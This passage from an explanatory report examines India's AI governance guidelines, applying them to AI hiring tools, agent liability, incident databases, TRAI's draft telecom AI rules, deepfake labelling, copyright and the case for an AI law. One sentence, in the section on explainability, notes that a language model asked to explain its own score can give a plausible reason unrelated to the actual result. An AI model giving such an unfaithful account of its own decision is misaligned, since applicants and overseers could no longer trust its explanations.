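The employer would have to work out who should receive its confidential reports. The guidelines' illustrative list of institutions responsible for AI includes regulators for banking, securities, insurance, telecoms and health, but no labour ministry or recruitment regulator.

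### A liability guide for AI agents

Dividing responsibility gets harder when a tool can act without waiting for a recruiter. An agent might shortlist applicants, order background checks from another company's agent and send rejections. An applicant could be rejected because of a false background check result before any employee saw it.

On 30 October 2026 the Data Security Council of India (DSCI), an industry body, released a liability guide for companies that use such agents. The guide explains how existing legal doctrines apply to autonomous systems from several vendors and proposes no new standards, according to Rediff's *DSCI Releases India-Focused AI Liability Guide For Agentic AI* (2026). Business Standard's *Data Security Council unveils AI liability guide for Indian enterprises* (2026) reported that the guide covers how to allocate liability among companies using AI, developers and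 service providers.

DSCI's chief executive, Vinayak Godse, said the aim was to move the discussion "from principle to practice". The guide may help an employer decide what to put in its contracts, but it does not change the law. A firm that follows it can show that it took some care but cannot claim immunity. DSCI calls the guide a live discussion paper that it will update with comments from industry.

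### Understandable by Design

Under the sixth sutra, users and regulators should get clear explanations of how a system works, what it means for the user and what outcomes the deployer intends, "to the extent technically feasible". RBI's committee instead wanted the organisations deploying AI to understand the outcomes themselves, and it did not include the feasibility limit. Its version is still worth applying, because an employer that does not understand the shortlist cannot explain it to anyone else.

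In the hiring example, the recruiter uses the tool and the applicant is only affected by it, so a literal reading of "user" would leave the applicant without an explanation. Other parts of the guidelines support a broader reading. The glossary defines transparency as giving information to "relevant stakeholders", and the committee singled out automated decisions that affect "life or livelihood" as well suited to technical transparency measures. An employer should therefore treat applicants as entitled to an explanation.

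Before people apply, the employer should tell them that an AI tool helps choose who gets an interview, what information it uses, and how to ask for an adjustment, such as extra time in a test. After a rejection, the employer should give the main reasons in plain language and explain how to correct a mistake or ask for a person to review the decision. "Your application did not meet our criteria" is too vague, because the applicant cannot tell whether anything went wrong.

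The regulator needs enough detail to check the employer's account. That includes the model version, the criteria the employer set, the test results for each group, the logs, and the names of the people who can overrule the tool. The regulator should also see which firm supplied each part of the system and what has changed since the tests.

The feasibility limit can excuse a firm from tracing exactly how billions of numbers inside a model produced one score, but not from disclosing that it uses AI or counting how many disabled applicants it shortlisted. Cost and trade secrets are not technical limits, and the guidelines already address trade secrets by letting firms report to regulators in confidence.

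Even if the model is opaque, the employer can find useful explanations by changing one detail in an application and running it again. If removing a 14-month career break moves someone from 900th place to 400th, the break clearly mattered. Asking a language model to explain its own score is less reliable, since it can produce a plausible reason that had little to do with the result.

An employer could also create the difficulty itself by buying an opaque tool when a simpler one would work as well. The sixth sutra calls understandability a "core design feature, not an afterthought", so the employer should compare how well the tools can be explained before buying one.

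### Safety, Resilience and Sustainability

The seventh sutra covers safeguards against harm, robustness, anomaly detection, early warnings and sparing use of resources. The FREE-AI version specifies physical, infrastructural and cyber risks. Both versions call for early warnings, but the RBI committee explains in much more detail how an AI system can fail without anyone noticing.

An AI model can keep running while its results get worse, so its failures can be harder to notice than ordinary computer failures, which usually stop the system. This often happens because the people it now assesses differ from those in its training data. The hiring tool might work well for city graduates but badly once the employer starts recruiting in small towns. RBI's committee recommended regular drills, a backup process, and models that can signal that they are "unavailable" when they fail. It also suggested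 that people check a sample of decisions, such as 1%.

A 1% random sample would contain only 22 of the 2,200 applications, about two of them from disabled people, so reviewers would almost certainly miss the gap. The employer should check more applications from small groups than a random sample would include. It could review all 164 disabled applicants whom the tool rejected.

The employer could check for early warning signs after the first 50 disabled applicants. At a shortlisting rate of 30%, the employer would expect about 15 of them on the shortlist. If there are only nine, the chance of a result that low or lower at that rate is about 4%. This evidence is too weak to prove a fault but strong enough to justify holding back rejections while someone investigates. Waiting until the end of the round would give much clearer evidence, but the harm would have happened by then.

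The sutra also encourages "lightweight" models, which use less energy and computing power. A small model may be enough for checking whether applicants have a required qualification, and it is often cheaper to test. But it may be worse at reading applications in some Indian languages, and it can produce the same 0.60 ratio as a large one. The sutra's preference is a reason to try a small model first, but that model still needs the fairness tests.

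### The proposed incident database

Early warnings help one employer, so MeitY's committee proposed a national database of AI incidents to help others learn from the same failure. It would be federated, meaning that a central system would search and collect data from smaller databases run by regulators or other authorised bodies. All of them would record incidents in the same format. A policymaker could then look up every reported case of a hiring tool disadvantaging disabled people, whichever body received the report.

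Companies, public bodies and individuals could all submit reports to the database. The committee wanted protocols to keep the reports confidential, and it did not want people to face the threat of penalties for submitting them. Officials would use patterns in the reports to improve risk classifications and oversight. The database would be separate from companies' complaints channels, so a job applicant who wants a decision reviewed would still have to go to the employer.

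The guidelines define an incident in two ways. The OECD definition, which the committee quotes, requires that the system led to some harm. The glossary definition also includes failures that could "potentially" cause harm. If the employer found the gap in a trial before rejecting anyone, only the glossary definition would clearly cover it. The glossary definition is better for a database meant to prevent harm because it includes near misses.

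The promise of no penalties also needs a clear limit. RBI's committee, drawing on aviation, said a report should not by itself lead to punishment if the firm disclosed everything and corrected the fault in time. Customers would still get compensation. MeitY's committee did not say whether a regulator could use a report as evidence of an earlier breach, and firms will want to know before they report anything serious. A sensible rule would protect a firm from being punished for reporting discrimination, but not for the discrimination itself. Separate legal duties, such as reporting cybersecurity incidents to CERT-In, would continue.

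### Whether voluntary accountability has any force

Most of these measures are voluntary, and critics can fairly say that the firms that most need them will ignore them. MeitY accepted part of this criticism in February 2026, when it acknowledged that voluntary frameworks "lack legal enforceability". Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) reported that by September, incidents involving AI agents had revived the debate over binding oversight and independent testing.

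The committee proposed starting with incentives and making some measures mandatory baselines as the industry matured. Firms that adopt voluntary safeguards could get access to regulatory sandboxes, technical help, public certification and venture capital. Competitors, civil society and parliamentary committees would put pressure on firms that don't.

A good argument for this order is that nobody yet knows which fairness threshold works best for hiring in India, and a bad rule can be hard to remove. If the law required a ratio of 0.8 at the shortlisting stage, an employer could interview enough disabled applicants to comply and then reject them all. Trying several measures first could expose problems like this.

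But incentives work poorly when a harm is hard to see. Rejected applicants know only their own result, and competitors cannot see the employer's data, so neither can detect the 12-point gap. An employer may be better off not measuring its shortlisting rates, because then it has nothing embarrassing to disclose. Evidence from volunteers would also be skewed, since careful firms are more likely to take part.

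A duty to measure shortlisting rates for different groups would therefore be a good candidate for an early mandatory baseline. The government could impose it without choosing a threshold, and the measurements would provide the evidence needed to choose one later. But the committee set no date or test for when an industry is mature enough for mandatory rules. It also expected sectoral regulators to enforce those rules, and no regulator on its list supervises recruitment across the economy. A mandatory baseline for the hiring tool would probably need a new legal duty and an authority to enforce it.

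## What regulators and the government have done with the sutras since

By early December 2026 the government had set up the coordinating bodies that the guidelines proposed and had made binding rules on AI-generated content, but it had produced much less of the guidance that firms need to apply the sutras. The action plan has no dates, so most of its items cannot be called late, but a year is long enough to fairly judge progress on the ones that MeitY's committee marked as short-term.

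### The coordinating bodies

The committee proposed an AI Governance Group (AIGG), a small permanent body to coordinate policy across ministries, and a Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC) to advise it. In April 2026 MeitY created the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG), essentially the AIGG with a wider remit. The founding memorandum, MeitY's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026), repeats functions the committee had suggested for the AIGG, such as coordinating policy across ministries and regulators. Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy* says the new group gives "formal effect" to the guidelines' recommendations on institutions.

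The membership changed more than the functions did. The table compares the members the committee suggested with those Nadkarni lists in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, a column for a privacy professionals' association.

| | AIGG as proposed | AIGEG as formed |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Principal Scientific Adviser | IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw, with Jitin Prasada as vice-chair |
| Ministries and departments | IT, home affairs, external affairs, science, telecoms | Telecoms, economic affairs, science |
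| Advisers | NITI Aayog, the Principal Scientific Adviser's office | NITI Aayog, the Principal Scientific Adviser, the chief economic adviser, the National Security Council Secretariat |
| Regulators | Telecoms, competition, data protection, banking, securities and others | None |

A minister can probably get departments to act more easily than a scientific adviser could. But leaving the regulators out of the AIGEG is a serious weakness, because the guidelines rely on them for enforcement. If a bank uses AI to screen job applicants, for example, both the Reserve Bank and the Data Protection Board may have an interest. The AIGEG can consult them, but neither takes part in its decisions.

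The "economic" part of the name reflects new work. According to Nadkarni, the group will study how AI affects jobs, draw up a ten-year plan for using AI, and sort possible uses into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer".

MeitY also set up the TPEC, which Digital India's *Government Constitutes Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026) calls a standing body supporting the AIGEG. MeitY's top civil servant chairs it. Nadkarni lists as members Balaraman Ravindran (who chaired the drafting committee), another IIT academic, and representatives of three industry bodies, including the Data Security Council of India. Nobody she names comes from a consumer or civil-liberties group, so the TPEC, like the drafting committee, seems to lack such members.

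Within weeks of the AIGEG's creation, unnamed officials described plans that went beyond the guidelines. They expected the group to push for a unified legal framework for AI companies, including developers of language models and chatbots, according to Aryan (2026), in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*. The framework would set boundaries for AI products, provide regulatory sandboxes, and apply to every company offering AI tools in India. The AIGEG itself had not published a proposal.

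### The rest of the action plan

The table covers every other item in the plan. The figures on computing and training come from the government's February 2026 explainer, which the Press Information Bureau published.

| Item | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| **Short term** | |
| Risk assessment and classification framework | No sign of a national framework |
| Review of gaps in the law | No published review; some work on separate topics, such as copyright |
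| Voluntary frameworks | Some exist, such as the telecom fairness standard and the liability guide for AI agents |
| Master circular listing the laws that apply to AI | No sign of one |
| Groundwork for incident database and complaints | Started in telecoms |
| Clear liability rules | None; the liability guide only explains existing law |
| Access to computing power and data | More than 38,000 graphics processors, against a target of 100,000; 9,500 datasets |
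| Public awareness and training | Under way, with a free introductory course and 570 data labs |
| Tools for safe and trusted AI | Projects under way on deepfake detection, bias and privacy |
| **Medium term** | |
| Common standards | Partial: a voluntary fairness standard and a draft on bias |
| Working national incident database | No sign of one |
| Amendments to existing law | Rules on AI-generated content in force since February 2026 |
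| Regulatory sandboxes in high-risk fields | Officials have discussed them; no sign of a pilot |
| AI in public digital infrastructure | Under way |
| **Long term** | |
| New laws | Consultation promised, then delayed |
| Monitoring, diplomacy and planning for future risks | Continuing tasks with no end point |

The government has made the most visible progress on supplying AI and training people to use it. Most of what is missing is guidance for firms on what to do.

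Without the risk framework, a company cannot look up whether India considers its system high-risk. Regulators may create their own frameworks, as the telecom regulator has begun to do. A bank and a mobile operator using the same fraud-detection model could then have to rate its risk differently.

The lack of a master circular is harder to excuse, because the circular would list the laws and good practices that apply to AI, and issuing it requires no new legal powers. The committee suggested that bodies such as the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which does research and gives technical advice, could write this kind of guidance. For now, firms have to rely on the illustrative list of laws in the guidelines' annexure.

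Work on reporting AI incidents began before the guidelines came out. In June 2025 the telecom department's engineering centre drafted a standard for recording AI failures, covering events such as network outages, power grid failures and security breaches (Grover, 2025, *Incident reporting is coming soon to an AI platform near you*). A federated database needs a common format like this, though the standard would not by itself create one.

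The compliance schedule is the only item with a timeframe. MeitY wrote that it "may publish a schedule" to make firms comply with the accountability measures "in the next 9-12 months", which could be the period for publishing the schedule or for complying with it. Either way, the period ended on 5 November 2026, and a month later there was no public sign of a schedule. MeitY did not break a firm promise, because it said only that it "may" publish one, but companies still do not know which voluntary measures might become compulsory, or when.

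### The telecom regulator's draft

The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) has made the clearest attempt to turn the sutras into duties. On 30 October 2026 it published draft guidelines on AI in telecom networks and services. *TRAI & AI* (Rai, 2026) describes them as based on the seven sutras. TRAI's stated purpose was to apply the national guidelines consistently across the sector, according to IANS's *TRAI releases draft guidelines on responsible use of AI in telecommunication networks* (2026). IANS dates the national guidelines to February 2026, when the government presented them again at its AI summit, but MeitY first released them in November 2025.

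TRAI's chairman, Anil Kumar Lahoti, had set out some of the thinking in September. He asked whether staff could quickly override a wrong decision and whether services would continue if an AI system became unavailable, according to The Pioneer's *TRAI chief urges safeguards and oversight for telecom AI* (2026). He also warned about systems wrongly flagging legitimate customers as harmful.

Suppose a mobile operator buys software that blocks numbers it suspects of fraud, and the software blocks a courier company. Under the draft, as EconoTimes' *India’s TRAI Proposes AI Rules for Applicable Authorized Telecom Entities* (2026) and Kumar (2026), in *TRAI proposes AI safety panels at telecom firms*, describe it, the operator would have to do the following:

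1. **Rate the software** as high, medium or low risk, under an AI policy that its board has approved. The rating depends on the software's importance to the network, its financial and operational effects, and its possible effects on customers.
2. **Test it before use**, including for fair results. The operator could check whether the software wrongly blocks small businesses more often than large ones.
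3. **Get approval** from a designated officer within the company.
4. **Monitor it**, with employees who can step in when it makes a wrong decision.
5. **Record and investigate the failure**. The operator would log AI incidents in one database and harm to customers in another. It would also report incidents of critical or high severity to TRAI.

The fourth step makes People First more specific. The sutra leaves final control with humans "as far as possible", while the step would require the operator to have employees who watch the software and can unblock the courier.

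On accountability, TRAI departs from the graded liability in MeitY's text. It would make operators "directly answerable" for AI failures even when a vendor supplied the system, according to Hindustan Times' *TRAI wants telcos to report serious AI failures to the regulator* (2026). This resembles the RBI committee's approach to banks, and it is better for the courier, which has a contract with the operator and may not know who wrote the software. The operator can recover money from the vendor through their contract, but a vendor that hides bad test results faces less direct pressure.

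The draft is only partly consistent with the national guidelines' advice to avoid mandatory approvals. An operator's own officer would give the approval, so the operator would not have to wait for TRAI before using a new system. But the requirement covers every AI system, including a chatbot that answers routine questions, which Kumar gives as an example of lower risk. TRAI gave no estimate of the cost. It could keep most of the benefit by requiring individual approval only for high- and medium-risk systems and letting operators approve low-risk ones as a group.

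TRAI's draft also sets out four levels of severity for reporting incidents, but TRAI has not defined them or set reporting deadlines, as Free Press Journal's *Human Oversight, Incident Reporting Mandatory* noted. So an operator cannot yet tell whether blocking 5,000 legitimate numbers for an hour would be reportable. The draft is not binding. Comments closed on 27 November 2026, and TRAI has set no date for a decision.

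### Binding rules on AI-generated content

The government moved faster to regulate deepfakes. Its amendment to the Information Technology Rules took effect on 20 February 2026, three and a half months after the guidelines came out. Pattanaik (2026) points out in *From Guidelines to Law* that the amendment contained India's first binding rules specifically about AI.

The amendment introduced a legal category, "synthetically generated information", and required platforms to detect, label and restrict harmful AI-generated content, according to Nadkarni. Labels had to be "prominently visible". By April the ministry was proposing a stricter standard that would require video labels to stay clearly visible from beginning to end. The scheme also includes an upfront disclosure for audio and permanent metadata for tracing content to the system that produced it.

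The amendment also shortened takedown times. Platforms have three hours, instead of 36, to remove unlawful content after a court or government order, whether or not AI produced it. For complaints about intimate images or impersonation, they have two hours instead of 24. A platform that fails to comply risks losing its immunity for what users post.

The labelling duty fits the guidelines' preference for light rules fairly well. Deepfakes already cause harm, a label lets people publish without prior approval, and the duty applies to a use of AI rather than the training of models. Metadata is also the kind of techno-legal measure the committee favoured.

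The takedown times are harder to reconcile with that preference. A platform with three hours to examine a political satire may simply remove it, since it could lose its immunity if it misses the deadline and faces little penalty for a mistaken removal. The case for speed is much stronger with intimate images, because a victim cannot undo the harm once people have copied them. A rule closer to the third sutra would keep the two-hour limit for those images and allow more time for disputes about whether speech is lawful.

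The Editors Guild of India and DIGIPUB, an association of digital publishers, demanded the "unconditional withdrawal" of the later proposals, and the Software Freedom Law Centre warned of unprecedented digital censorship, Nadkarni reported.

### Copyright

The guidelines favoured a copyright exception for text and data mining, which would let developers copy works to train models without permission or payment. But in December 2025 a committee under the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade, which is responsible for copyright, completed a working paper that rejected the exception and recommended a compulsory licence instead.

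Under that licence, a developer with lawful access to a Tamil newspaper's archive could train a model on it, and the newspaper could not refuse. The developer would owe royalties from the resulting system's revenue, which a central body would collect and pass on to writers and publishers. Nasscom, the technology industry's main association, dissented and supported an exception, which would give developers the same access without requiring them to pay.

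The sutra Innovation over Restraint does not settle this disagreement, because the choice affects who gets the money as well as how quickly firms can build models. Small developers might struggle to pay royalties, and small publishers would gain little from a right to refuse because they could not afford to enforce it.

The committee promised a second paper, on the authorship and protection of AI-generated works, within two months. It had not prepared the paper by October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). The AIGEG is supposed to resolve conflicts like this, but the department responsible for copyright is not among the members Nadkarni lists.

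### The move towards a law

In December 2025 the government told Parliament that a separate AI law was not needed at that stage, but by July 2026 the IT Secretary was saying it was probably time to consider "a separate legislation", as Pattanaik recounts.

On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. He called safety "the most important point" and named deepfakes as a particular concern, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). He also said legislation alone could not govern AI and India needed a "techno-legal solution", with industry mainly responsible for dealing with the risks. Free Press Journal's *Govt Plans To Release Consultation Paper On AI Regulation Within A Month* also listed psychological risks and skills training among the topics. Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month*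 (2026) reported that the paper would be the foundation of India's regulatory framework for AI.

Vaishnaw went further on 23 October and said AI's risks now warranted a law and more regulation. He said human oversight should cover AI systems and their uses, but he did not propose specific duties or explain what had changed his mind, according to EconoTimes.

MeitY did not publish the paper that month. On 6 December Hindustan Times reported that the ministry had delayed publication, citing developments in advanced AI models, amid global concerns about AI and encryption. The day before, Anthropic and OpenAI had announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

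This is a fair reason to revise what a paper says about the most capable models, but a weaker reason to hold back the rest, because questions such as who compensates a wrongly rejected job applicant don't depend on what the newest model can do.

### The arguments for and against a law

Pattanaik argues that India needs a law that binds the state as well as business. His main example is Samagra Vedika, a welfare system in the state of Telangana. It wrongly matched a widow's husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner who had a similar name, and her family lost its subsidised rice. The system dropped thousands of families, who then had to prove that they were poor enough to qualify. No law required an official to explain the decision or review it.

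The sutras describe what went wrong quite well. Officials accepted the system's answer without a proper human check, and the family got no explanation. But the sutras gave her no way to challenge the decision. No regulator on the committee's list supervises a state government's welfare department the way the Reserve Bank supervises banks.

Pattanaik also objects to how the government makes its binding rules. One ministry issues most of them under the Information Technology Act, without a vote in Parliament, so it can reverse them just as easily. In March 2024 MeitY told companies to get permission before releasing "unreliable" AI models, then dropped the requirement about two weeks later after an industry backlash. An Act of Parliament would be harder to change, which would give firms more certainty and citizens more protection. He would borrow the risk-based design of the European Union's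 AI Act while learning from Europe's difficulties with it.

The best argument for keeping to guidelines is that existing law can already deal with many harms, while AI changes too quickly for a detailed statute to keep up. In its February explainer, the Press Information Bureau said that existing law can address many harms and warned that increasingly autonomous systems make it hard for any regulatory framework to stay current. Two court cases give some support to the claim about existing law, since neither court needed an AI law. Nadkarni reported that in April 2026 the Bombay High Court indicated that it would order the removal of deepfakes of the actor Kartik Aaryan, and that six days later the Delhi High Court protected another film star, Allu Arjun. Sectoral rules can also be more precise than a general statute, as TRAI's draft shows.

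But these cases mainly show that existing law works for people who can afford to use it. Aaryan sued several companies for 150 million rupees, while a family that has lost its food ration is unlikely to hire a lawyer. The worry about speed also applies less to the Telangana case, where the failure was a mistaken match between two names. A duty to explain refusals and have an official review them would not go out of date when a better model appeared.

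A short law could therefore impose a few lasting duties on public bodies and companies, such as giving reasons, providing human review and compensating people for wrongful losses. Regulators could then set the technical requirements for each sector and update them as the technology changes. This would preserve much of the flexibility the committee wanted, although Parliament would still have to decide who enforces the duties against the government itself.
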